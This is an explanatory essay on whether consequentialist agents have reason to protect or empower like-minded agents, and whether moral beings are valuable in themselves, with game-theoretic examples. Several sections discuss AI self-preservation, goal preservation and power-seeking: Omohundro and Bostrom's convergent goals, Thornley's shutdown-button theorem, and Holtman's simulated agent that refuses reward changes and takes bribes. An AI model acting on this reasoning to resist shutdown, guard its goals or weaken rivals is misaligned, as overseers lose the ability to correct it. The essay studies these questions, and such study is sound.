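# Would a consequentialist favour the survival of agents who share its values, and is creating moral beings an end in itself?

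## The question and the terms it needs

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. Much of what results from an act depends on which other agents are around and what they are trying to do. A person who wants less cruelty in the world would therefore seem to have a reason to keep alive others who want the same, and to help them gain influence. How far does that reason extend? And are good people worth having in the world apart from anything they bring about? Both questions belong to decision theory as much as to ethics.

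In 2013, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued over both questions. The post that started the argument attacked total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, and borrowed an axiom from the economist Robin Hanson, that morality should exist. One reader found the axiom close to meaningless. This reader said that "should" relates a being, its morality and the acts open to it, as in "Joe should keep his promise". The axiom does not identify who has the duty, the reader objected, and beings that do not exist can hardly have a duty to bring themselves about. The post's author replied that the axiom was shorthand for saying that existing creatures who know what is moral and act on it should ensure that creatures like themselves continue to exist.

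The reader could accept much of the claim when it was put that way. It might not hold for every morality, but it seemed likely for consequentialist ones, because values have a better chance of being realised when someone exists to promote them. The reader then extended the argument from agents' existence to their power. A consequentialist will want to strengthen others who aim at the same consequences, and probably to weaken those whose moralities conflict with its own. This reasoning applies equally to non-human agents such as "Clippy", the forum's name for the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only ultimate goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Clippy should make sure that other agents with its values survive.

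The post's author agreed that this was one good reason to create moral beings, but held that creating them is also a terminal goal of morality, something to pursue for its own sake, provided that they live worthwhile lives. Another reader replied that this depends on whose morality is in question, and restated the claim to say that, according to a given morality, a world with beings who know what that morality requires is better than a world without them, other things being equal. The reader thought this true of ordinary human morality but false of the morality of the Pebblesorters, an imagined species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of prime number. A Pebblesorter cares how many Pebblesorters there are only because more of them will make more correct heaps.

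The reader who had objected to "should" also objected that a ranking of worlds is only a preference, and a preference does not give anyone a duty. For example, a person can prefer a world in which they have magical powers without anyone being obliged to provide them.

The exchange contains two claims. The instrumental claim is that a consequentialist agent has a reason to favour the survival and power of agents who share its values, because they make the outcomes it values more likely. The terminal claim is that the existence of moral beings is good in itself. Testing either claim requires defining some terms, because the participants used several of the key words in more than one sense.

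### Results, utility and well-being

Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* dates consequentialism to the mid-twentieth century, when it appeared as a generalisation of the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Utilitarians hold that an option is right because it promotes happiness, while consequentialists allow that there may be goods other than happiness.

The theory is therefore incomplete without an account of which results are good, and that account is hard to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with an official who sets speed limits. If the official counts deaths, an accident adds none to the total, because everyone who dies on the road would have died eventually. Counting the amount of life instead would make a long unhappy life as good as a long happy one. The most traditional answer among consequentialists is that only happiness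 is good in itself.

The instrumental claim hardly depends on which answer is right. It concerns consequentialist agents, meaning agents that choose acts by how good the expected results are according to their own values, whatever those values are, so a paperclip maximiser counts as one.

A utility function represents an agent's values as a numerical ranking of outcomes. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates this with a very simple decision about a sister who has pneumonia. There are two outcomes: she lives, with utility 1, or she dies, with utility 0. There are two actions, giving her penicillin or withholding it. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, summed over all the outcomes:

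EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Penicillin comes to 0.9 and no penicillin to 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin.

A reader replying to Ghatanathoah, who wrote the 2013 post, pointed out that scaling or shifting all the utilities uniformly doesn't change any decision (*All of Ghatanathoah's Comments + Replies*). If the sister's survival is set at 100 and her death at 50, the expected utilities become 95 and 65, and the choice is the same. Two agents can therefore share values even if their numbers differ, as long as they rank outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same way. For the same reason, we can't say that one agent's 10 is more than another's 5 without a further assumption that puts both on a common scale.

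"Utility" can mean either how highly an agent ranks an outcome or the agent's well-being, and the 2013 discussion confused the two. Suppose a woman takes on a task that will make her miserable, because it greatly helps a stranger and she believes it is right. Her utility in the first, decision-theoretic sense is higher than if she had refused, because she gets the outcome she ranks higher, but her well-being is lower. The post's author had meant something like well-being, and added a footnote after another reader noticed the confusion. The two senses differ most for a paperclip maximiser, which has a utility function but perhaps no well-being, because it does not care about its own experiences.

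### Means and ends

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something the agent values because it helps bring about something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person who pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. On hearing that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the person takes the keys out again, because they were valuable only as a means of getting chocolate.

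The decision about the sister involves no instrumental values, because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear once the model includes intermediate steps. If a state B tends to lead to C however B is reached, an agent who wants C can plan by first looking for a way to reach B. Valuing B is a shortcut in the calculation, and the agent should drop it wherever B would not lead to C. For example, a driver who wants a car door open in order to get in would not rip it off with a steam shovel. Instrumental values also change with factual beliefs. Someone who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it to the sister, but would still love her as much.

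Allies are a B of this kind. Suppose that an agent wants some result G, and gives G utility 1 and its absence utility 0. It thinks that G has probability q if a certain like-minded agent exists and probability p if not. Suppose too that it gives a utility of m to the mere existence of the other agent, whatever that agent achieves, and that the two sorts of value simply add up. Then

EU(other exists) − EU(other does not exist) = (q − p) + m

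The instrumental claim is about q − p. The terminal claim is that m is above zero when the other agent is a moral being and the ranking is a moral one. Neither quantity determines the other. The instrumental claim is true for a Pebblesorter, but the terminal claim has no counterpart because m is zero. For the Pebblesorter, q − p is positive as long as another agent's help means more heaps. If the pebbles run out, q − p also falls to zero, and the Pebblesorter has no reason left to want other agents around.

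The reverse case takes more care, since good people usually do good things. Two villages might be so remote that nothing in either will ever affect anyone outside. Their inhabitants are equally happy and treat one another equally well, but in the first village they do so because they see that it is right, and in the second out of a habit none of them has thought about. Someone who thinks it is better for the world to contain the first village, though it produces nothing extra, accepts the terminal claim where q − p is zero. The difference can also be negative. A clumsy campaigner may set back a cause he sincerely believes in, and someone who accepted the terminal claim could still be glad that he exists.

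If m includes any of the good that one expects the other agent to do, the formula counts that good twice, because it is already in q − p. Many people feel that the world is better for having good people in it. That feeling is weak evidence for the terminal claim unless they set aside the good those people do, and few people do this when they consult their intuitions.

### Aims that only sound alike

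An agent that acts on its own values need not be selfish, because those values can be about other people. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother helps her son only for the pleasure of believing that he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached more importance to that decision than to the alternatives. That is true, but it changes the subject from outcomes to actions. Her act had the highest expected utility for her because she ranked the futures in which her son lives above those in which he does not.

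An agent-relative aim, such as "my own comfort", refers to whoever holds it, while an agent-neutral aim, such as "less suffering", can be stated without mentioning its holder. Philosophers and forum writers disagree about whether an agent with purely agent-relative aims can be a consequentialist. On a strict definition, a consequentialist ranking must stay the same when two people swap places and nothing else changes, which rules out giving oneself extra weight. On the looser definition from decision theory, anyone who maximises expected utility is a consequentialist, including egoists. The looser definition suits a discussion that has to cover paperclip maximisers.

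Two egoists, Ann and Ben, would both say that they want "my own pleasure". But if both are in pain and there is only one dose of morphine, each prefers to be the one who gets it. The word "my" refers to a different person in each answer, so they have different utility functions: Ann's measures Ann's pleasure and Ben's measures Ben's. Making Ben more like Ann would not remove the conflict, since even a perfect copy of Ann would want the morphine for itself. The instrumental claim therefore gives Ann no reason to keep Ben alive, though she may have other reasons, such as his usefulness to her.

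The opposite mistake is also possible. The mother and father of an only child may each want "my child" to flourish. Both aims are agent-relative in form, but they refer to the same child, so the parents rank outcomes the same way as far as that aim goes. Agent-neutral aims do not raise this problem, because "less suffering" has the same target whoever wants it, but with agent-relative aims one has to compare how the agents rank outcomes.

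Agents can also share values to different degrees. A reader of the 2013 post asked about a being that had 19 of the 20 components of one's moral system, or only 5. The author replied that a being with partial morality may be partially worth creating, at least if the components matter equally and the whole is no more than the sum of its parts, but thought both conditions were probably false.

### Two uses of the word "moral"

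The participants in 2013 also meant different things by "morality". The reader who made the instrumental claim often used the word for any agent's values, particularly those of non-human agents, so that Clippy has a morality which other paperclip maximisers share. The post's author used it only for a concern with people's well-being and with what sorts of creatures there ought to be. Most humans have this concern, but in the author's view paperclip maximisers and sociopaths do not. The reader objected that Clippy will take an interest in human well-being to the extent that it affects the supply of paperclips. The author replied that this interest is only instrumental, and that a concern has to be terminal to count as morality.

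Most people use "morals" more narrowly than "any agent's values". Someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate does not disapprove of people who prefer chocolate, and few would say that the chess computer Deep Blue had morals because it had the goal of winning. Several proposals were made for where to draw the line, but none settles the matter. One participant proposed that moral preferences are those a person holds whether or not they ever perceive the outcome. For example, someone who wants other people not to suffer does not want merely to be deluded into thinking they aren't suffering. This test correctly excludes ice cream and chess, but it includes the paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips to exist whether it sees them or not. Another suggestion was that moral values involve approval and disapproval at several levels, so that people punish an attitude and also punish those who fail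 to punish it. The maximiser might well do the same for as long as humans had enough power to be worth influencing. The post's author offered a looser set of criteria: moral preferences reach beyond one's own experience, concern the well-being of people and which people to create, and are usually impartial in some respects. A parent's love reaches beyond the parent's own experience but is not impartial, since parents give up far more for their children than anyone owes a stranger.

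A moral being must also know what is moral, which raises the question of what kind of mind that requires. In the comments under *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree*, one reader granted that rabbits, being social, might have something like morality, but held that "should" arises only for a creature that has a choice and can reason about it. The reader considered a dog that two people call at once. It looks from one to the other, seems to think, and goes to one of them, but the reader doubted that it reasoned about the choice.

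The conclusion to draw from the Pebblesorters depends on how "moral" is used. In the broad use, they have a morality that places no terminal value on its own followers, so not every morality does. In the narrow use, they have no morality, and their indifference is no evidence about what morality values. The post's author could therefore accept the example without giving up any claim. The reader who introduced the Pebblesorters agreed that human morality seems to value moral beings terminally, but gave no argument for this. The instrumental claim depends less on the meaning of "moral". It requires two agents that rank outcomes the same way, a condition that two paperclip maximisers meet as well as two saints do.

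## The argument that shared values give a reason to protect and empower others

The instrumental claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A consequentialist agent has a reason to do whatever makes the outcomes it values more likely.
2. Agents who share its values will try to bring about those same outcomes.
3. Their efforts make the outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be.
4. What these agents add is worth more than it costs to protect or strengthen them, and more than anything else the agent could get for the same cost.

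The first three premises give the agent some reason to want such allies around. The fourth is needed to show that the agent should make any effort on their behalf, because many things are useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives the example of wealth. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

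By a parallel argument, an agent has a reason to weaken others whose values conflict with its own, because they will try to bring about outcomes that exclude the ones it wants. It should do so if the drawbacks are small enough and no other course does better.

The second premise needs slightly more than agreement about outcomes, because allies also have to act on the shared ranking at least some of the time. Someone may agree that a famine relief bill ought to pass and still refuse to bribe a legislator, or stay at home on the day of the vote.

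### What one more ally is worth

The worth of an ally depends on how many the agent already has. Let V be the value of success, p(n) the probability of success with n allies, and c the cost of supporting one more, measured on the same scale as V. The next ally is then worth

V[p(n + 1) − p(n)] − c

A historian who is too ill to search for a lost manuscript might still want someone to find it. If each searcher has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the probability that at least one of n searchers succeeds is p(n) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The first searcher raises this probability from zero to 10%, but the eleventh adds only about 3.5 percentage points. The first ten all fail about 35% of the time, and the eleventh has a 10% chance of finding the manuscript in those cases.

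If the manuscript is worth 1,000 to the historian and each searcher costs 50, the first searcher has a net expected value of 100 − 50 = 50. The seventh adds about 3, and the eighth about −2. The historian should therefore stop at seven, which gives her a 52% chance of success, although she would still welcome an eighth who cost nothing.

Not every task has such diminishing returns. If lifting a stone takes four people, the first three achieve nothing until the fourth joins them, so an agent who considered recruits one at a time would never recruit anyone. A second searcher also adds nothing if they look in the same archives in the same order as the first. People who share values have often had the same teachers and read the same books, so real allies probably add less than we would calculate by assuming that they search independently. An ally who wants the same outcome but has different hunches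 about how to get it can add more than a perfect copy of the agent.

### Rivals, and when to trade with them

Unlike the historian, most people who want to change the world have opponents. Strengthening their allies can achieve much more or much less than weakening their rivals.

Suppose that a side's chance of getting its way equals its share of all the power in play, and that the agent's side has 10 units of power and its rivals have 90. Its chance is then 10%. Adding an ally with one unit of power raises this to 11/101, or 10.9%, while removing a rival with one unit raises it only to 10/99, or 10.1%, so recruitment is almost nine times as effective. A side that has 90 units against 10 gains about nine times as much from removing a rival as from adding an ally. In general, if the agent's side has A units and its rivals have R, a small addition to A raises the side's chance about R/A times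 as much as an equal subtraction from R. Small movements therefore do better to recruit, while dominant ones have the most to gain from suppressing the opposition. For the weaker side, persuading a rival to change sides is better than either, since it raises the share to 11/100.

A bargain can beat all of these. Suppose the two sides are contesting a region of hills and plains. The agent wants forest, and the hills alone would give it 30% of what it wants from the region. Its rivals want farmland, and the hills would give them only 5% of what they want. If they fight and the winner takes the whole region, the agent can expect 10% of what it wants, or 10.9% with one more ally, and its rivals can expect 90%. If they agree that the agent gets the hills and its rivals get the plains, the agent gets 30% and the rivals get 95%. The agent would need 29 more allies to do as well by fighting.

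Trade is better than recruitment or sabotage when the sides care about different things in different proportions, can rely on each other to keep their word, and can strike a bargain using few resources. If both sides valued every acre in the same proportions, they would have nothing to exchange, though they could still avoid a fight by dividing the land. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that an agent may even want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it more readily. Such an agent changes its goals slightly because doing so serves the goals it started with.

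One agent can also have power without others losing by it. In an example from Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a group of friends is ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other topping by suggesting it. Each therefore has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. The argument for weakening others depends on both conditions.

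### The agent's own survival

An agent's future self is also an ally, and usually the one whose values it can be surest of. The same argument therefore supports self-preservation, without assuming that life is desirable in itself. The agent should stay alive when its survival makes the outcomes it values more likely, by enough to outweigh the downsides of preserving itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to avoid being shut down, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that this is because the system is still working in nearly all the futures in which its goal is achieved.

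The argument can also imply that an agent should let itself die. Suppose an agent would achieve 100 units of what it values if it carried on alone, its like-minded successors would achieve 160, and there are only enough supplies for one or the other. The agent should give way, because the outcome is better by 60 according to its own values. It would refuse only if it also placed a terminal value of more than 60 on its own survival, which its successors would not share.

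Suppose the successors share the agent's values with probability r and otherwise achieve nothing of value. The agent should then give way when 160r is greater than 100, or when r is above 62.5%. If successors with different values would do 40 units of harm, r has to be above 70%. An agent that doesn't care about its own life may therefore still try to survive because it distrusts its successors.

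*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that covers both cases. Thornley considers an agent with a shutdown button and makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. The agent will stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown.

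Thorstad adds that survival can help an agent achieve one of its goals while hindering others. An agent that wanted both to make paperclips and to respect people's wishes might let them switch it off, even though it would make more paperclips if it kept running. Whether an agent has reason to survive therefore depends on all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

### The archbishop and the chambermaid

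The English philosopher William Godwin applied this kind of reasoning to a rescue in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A building is on fire, and the rescuer can save only one of the two people inside. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a political and moral tale. The other is a chambermaid, who is the rescuer's mother. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), Godwin concluded on consequentialist grounds that the rescuer must save Fénelon.

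Godwin later changed the chambermaid to a valet. In that version, reprinted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin*, Fénelon's book cures thousands of readers of some error or vice and the resulting unhappiness. Each reader then becomes a better member of society and helps to improve others. Fénelon is therefore an ally who produces more allies, and the probability that he adds should include whatever they go on to do. Godwin wrote that if he had been the valet himself, he ought to have chosen to die.

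Shared values matter less in this case than they may seem to. A vain man who wrote for money would have had as strong a claim to be rescued as Fénelon if his book improved its readers just as much. A saintly chambermaid whose goodness reached only her own household would have had a weaker claim. To a consequentialist, shared values are mainly evidence of what people will do, and they hardly matter when there is better evidence, such as a half-finished manuscript.

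The part about the mother caused the most offence. Godwin had asked what magic in the word "my" could overturn everlasting truth, and the clergyman Samuel Parr was among those who attacked him for putting mankind before family and friends. Godwin replied to Parr in 1801 and admitted some errors, most of which he had already corrected in later editions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, he came to see the neglect of feeling and private affections as among the first edition's faults.

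Thomas (2019), in *William Godwin*, describes two concessions in the second edition that affect the argument more directly. Godwin admitted that finding the right answer to a moral question is far harder than he had suggested. A rescuer at the fire does not know whether Fénelon will finish the book or whether it will improve anybody, but does know that the other person will die if left behind. The possible benefit to thousands may still be large enough to justify saving Fénelon, but this is no longer obvious.

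Godwin also conceded that reasoning cannot move people to act unless they care about the outcome. Most people care much more about their mothers than about the moral improvement of strangers. On the looser, decision-theoretic definition of consequentialism, a son who ranks outcomes this way is also a consequentialist, and the four premises imply that he should save his mother. Godwin's conclusion requires the further premise that the rescuer's values are impartial, which Godwin's critics rejected.

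Godwin's support for the instrumental claim is also uncertain because he held that the good consists largely in the growth of truth and wisdom. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places his position closer to perfectionism, the view that human excellence is good in itself, than to utilitarianism. When he wrote that "the life of Fenelon was really preferable to that of the valet", he may have meant that Fenelon's life would do more good, which supports the instrumental claim, or that a wiser life is a better thing for the world to contain, which comes close to the terminal claim.

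### Common aims

Godwin expected the valet and the rescuer to reach the same answer. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a general reason for this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Consequentialism, as he understood it, is agent-neutral, meaning that it gives all agents the same moral aims. Common-sense morality gives different agents different aims, for example by telling parents to put their own children first.

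The difference shows up when two parents can each give either a small benefit to their own child or a larger one to the other's child. Both children get the small benefit if each parent puts their own child first, but the larger one if both parents aim at what is best for the children. Parents who share this aim also have no reason to worry about which of them has more power, since either would use it in the same way. The second premise is false for the two egoists who both want "my own pleasure".

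However, consequentialists don't all have the same aims. A utilitarian and a perfectionist may both want the best outcome but disagree about which outcome that is, and a paperclip maximiser disagrees with both. Parfit's point holds among people who agree about what is good. Even they can oppose each other if they disagree about the facts. Two people who both want fewer deaths from malaria may campaign against each other if one believes a new vaccine is dangerous.

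### Keeping the same goals

An agent can count on its future self as an ally only if its values last. Omohundro therefore thought that a goal-directed system would try to protect its goal from change, as well as to survive, acquire resources and become more efficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. Tarsney quotes his definition of a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates Bostrom's reason for counting goal preservation among these, which is that agents are more likely to act in future to achieve their present goals if they still have them. A paperclip maximiser can foresee that if someone turned it into a paperclip minimiser, it would presumably leave the world with fewer paperclips.

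Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, worked out the consequences in a toy simulation. An agent runs a car factory and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. At some point, people press a button to stop petrol production, and after that the reward for each new petrol car is −2. Holtman added a correction to the reward function so that the agent would not lobby people to press the button earlier or later than they otherwise would. At the third step, the agent can replace its reward function without losing any production, which in effect lets it choose its successor.

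If the new function gives 1.5 for an electric car before the button press, the agent is indifferent to the change, because petrol cars still bring a higher reward and the successor would build exactly the same cars. If the new function gives 2 or more, the agent refuses the change, because the successor might build electric cars, which are worth less under the present function. A successor with slightly different values is no loss if it behaves the same way, like the vain author who writes as good a book as Fénelon.

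The simulated agent can also be bribed. In one version, a magical cat offers it extra petrol cars if it will delete the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, which evidently make up for what it loses by having a successor that lobbies. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But such a large penalty makes the agent easy to blackmail. Anyone who threatened to alter its reward function could extort two cars from it, even if the threat was barely credible. An agent that placed an enormous terminal value on its allies' existence would be vulnerable to hostage-taking for the same reason.

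Holtman defined the agent to have perfect foresight and to score the future by its present reward function. The simulation therefore shows what the argument implies for an agent that already fits the premises, but it is not evidence that people or real machines reason this way.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that rationality about means requires taking the necessary means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has at the time. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

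A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and leave the wall unfinished. When she decides whether to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that keeping this goal is a necessary means to achieving it. The critic argued that if she does not press the button, she is irrational at that moment, whatever she wants the next day.

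The critic seems to be right about consequentialist agents. They judge the expected results of each choice by the values they hold when they make it, and those results include what their future selves will do. Southan and colleagues may be right about agents whose weaker goals guide what they do today without making them care about tomorrow. But such agents would also have no reason to protect their allies for tomorrow's sake.

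### Allies who agree only in part, and clumsy ones

Almost no two people rank all outcomes the same way, so the second premise is usually only partly true. An agent can judge a partial ally by adding up the ally's expected effects on everything she cares about. Suppose a hunter wants the government to protect a marsh, which she values at 80, and to keep hunting legal, which she values at 20. A campaigner wants to protect the marsh and ban hunting. If he raises the chance of protection by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance that hunting stays legal by 30, the hunter gains 8 and loses 6. She should welcome him, provided she gives up less than 2 to support him. If he lowers the chance of legal hunting by 50 points, she loses 10 and is better off without him, even though they agree about what matters most to her.

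How good an ally someone is therefore depends on where they will make a difference, not only on how many values they share. If the marsh is already safe, the only thing the campaigner can still contribute is the ban. So a partial ally can become an opponent because the joint project has succeeded, without either party changing its mind.

The third premise fails when an ally is sufficiently incompetent. Suppose a clumsy man joins the search for the historian's manuscript. He has the usual 10% chance of finding it, but also a 5% chance of knocking over a lamp and burning it before anyone gets to it. If he is the only searcher, he raises the probability of success from zero to 9.5%, and the historian should be grateful for him. If eleven careful people are already searching, he lowers it from 68.6% to 68.2%. His values and abilities are the same in both cases, but in the second he is a liability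 because the others would probably have found the manuscript without him. Extra allies can also do harm in other ways, even when each of them is competent.

### Agents whose desires nobody knows

Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict what an agent would do without knowing what it wanted. If they were right, we could expect almost any consequentialist to protect itself and its goals, accumulate power, and presumably look after like-minded agents. Gallow uses decision theory to test the first part of this prediction. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. For every set of desires that favours staying alive, for example, another favours dying.

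When Sia makes several choices in a row, she is more likely to take options that leave her more choices later, but this is not the same as a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again each time she survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe.

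Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires so that she will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she can have whichever prize she now prefers. There are three possible outcomes: a with changed desires, a with the old ones, and b with the old ones. If the values she now assigns to these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so the odds are two to one in favour of keeping them. Gallow acknowledges exceptions, such as a Sia whose only goal is to press a button that will change her goals.

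Gallow does not discuss allies, but the same calculation applies to them. If Sia must let a deputy choose between a and b, and can appoint either someone who shares her desires or someone who will certainly choose a, the odds are again two to one that she will prefer the deputy who shares her desires. The bias towards agents who share one's values may therefore have a stronger basis than the bias towards survival, from which people usually derive it. But it is still only a bias, and it does not imply that Sia would give up much to get such a deputy or that she will ever have the opportunity to appoint one.

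A reader on LessWrong objected that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling the ones on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow answered that his results were about every decision, and that he had not set out to prove anything about a particular one. This is a fair reply for one-off choices. For longer sequences of choices, though, much depends on which decisions an agent is likely to face, and Gallow does not assign probabilities to those in his paper.

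Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. Survival is normally such a position, because a living agent can do nothing, just like a dead one, but can usually do other things too. Tarsney and Gallow disagree because Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that living and doing nothing gives the agent the same outcomes as dying. Gallow lets Sia care about the difference, so her random desires may favour being dead. Tarsney's assumption is the natural one for an agent that wants only paperclips, since its own survival doesn't change how much it values a paperclip.

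But Tarsney also shows that many positions cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position because it guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. If the agent is happy with just one outcome, it prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

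Someone choosing whom to empower faces the same problem. A cautious ally who is good at preventing disasters suits the first agent, and an ambitious one who sometimes achieves great things suits the second. The argument from shared values doesn't determine which ally to support unless the agent's values are known. This limits what one can predict about unknown agents, but an agent can still apply the argument to itself, since it presumably knows what it wants and can estimate the probabilities.

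According to Tarsney, an agent's attraction to power is most predictable when it has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every set of goals makes that attractive. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument in a crowded world, where no one can hope for so much power, and where seeking it is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Allies matter most in the crowded world. An agent with nearly absolute power would succeed almost as often without them, so p(n + 1) − p(n) is close to zero, and even a small drawback would make them not worth keeping.

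## Game models in which an agent gains from allies whose aims differ

The argument from shared values covers what an ally does but not how others react when they learn whom the agent has put in charge. Those reactions can matter more than the ally's own work, so an agent may do best with a delegate whose aims differ from its own.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) thought that it may be rational to choose irrational partners. For example, a business that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency can no longer hear its debtors' pleas. An extortionist who employs sadists makes people believe a threat that he might be unwilling to carry out himself.

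He illustrated this with a small game. Carol chooses left or right, and Ray sees her choice and then chooses up or down. A third person makes no choice but also gains something from each outcome.

| Choices | Carol gets | Ray gets | Third person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Left, down | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, down | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If Ray replies for himself, he will answer left with up and right with down. Carol foresees this and chooses right, so she gets 5 and Ray gets 1. The third person does better from up whatever Carol chooses. If Ray permanently lets the third person reply for him, Carol can get only 3 from left or 2 from right, so she chooses left and Ray gets 5. Even if he has to pay the third person's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3 instead of 1. A delegate with exactly Ray's preferences would not have helped him, because Carol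 would have chosen right again.

John Vickers applied the idea to business in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985, reprinted 1989). Firm A is considering entering a market where firm B has a monopoly, and would profit only if B did not fight. Once A has entered, B loses less by accommodating it than by fighting, but B would earn most if A stayed out. If B's owners have appointed a manager who would fight for market share at any cost, A has a reason to stay out, and B avoids a costly fight.

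### Two firms and a sales bonus

Economists call this strategic delegation. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) model owners who care only about profit but can choose what their managers care about. The owners set the managers' incentives first, and then the managers compete.

Suppose that two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. Price minus unit cost is 12 − Q, where Q is total output. The first firm's profit is then

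q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)

For any given q₂, the first firm's profit is greatest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. By the same reasoning, the second firm's best output is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4 units. Total output is then 8, the margin on each unit is 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now suppose only the first owner appoints a manager and rewards him with 3 extra per unit sold. The manager acts as if the margin were 15 − Q, so he produces (15 − q₂)/2. The rival still produces (12 − q₁)/2. The first firm therefore produces 6 units and the rival 3. Total output is 9, so the margin is 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. The manager sells more than a profit-maximiser would at that price, but his willingness to do so makes the rival cut back, and the owner gains 2 overall.

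These profits leave out the manager's pay. The bonus in this example is 18, and if the owner added it to a normal salary, it would use up everything the firm earned. Fershtman and Judd assume that the owner can lower the fixed part of the salary until total pay is no more than the manager could earn elsewhere.

A bonus of 3 is the best choice for an owner who delegates alone. If the bonus is s, the first firm produces 4 + 2s/3, the rival produces 4 − s/3, and the margin is 4 − s/3. The first firm's profit is therefore

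(4 + 2s/3)(4 − s/3) = 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9

which is greatest at s = 3.

The rival's owner can do the same. If that owner pays a bonus of t, the first owner's best bonus is 3 − t/4. The rival's best reply has the same form, so the bonuses are equal at equilibrium, where s = 3 − s/4 and s = 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 units, the margin is 12 − 9.6 = 2.4, and each earns 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52. Both owners would be better off if neither delegated. But an owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept it would earn only 10.24, so neither has a reason to drop it.

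An owner who delegates alone therefore gains at the rival's expense, but both owners are worse off if both delegate. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

If firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the owners want less aggressive managers. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price above cost and r is its rival's. Two profit-maximisers each set p at 4 and earn 32. An owner can instead penalise the manager for each unit sold, which leads him to charge more and makes it profitable for the rival to do the same. If both owners choose the best penalty, about 0.55 per unit, they charge 4.36 above cost and earn about 33.3 each. Sklivas likewise found that delegation makes competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices more collusive. A delegate with different aims can therefore help an agent by changing how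 its rivals act, whether the delegate is more aggressive than the agent or less.

The number of rivals also matters. When n firms compete in quantities, each owner in the example chooses a bonus of 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). This is zero for a monopolist, who has nobody to influence, 1.07 with ten firms and 0.12 with a hundred. Fershtman and Judd proved that managers become profit-maximisers as the number of firms approaches infinity. With many rivals, one manager's aims affect the others too little to be worth distorting.

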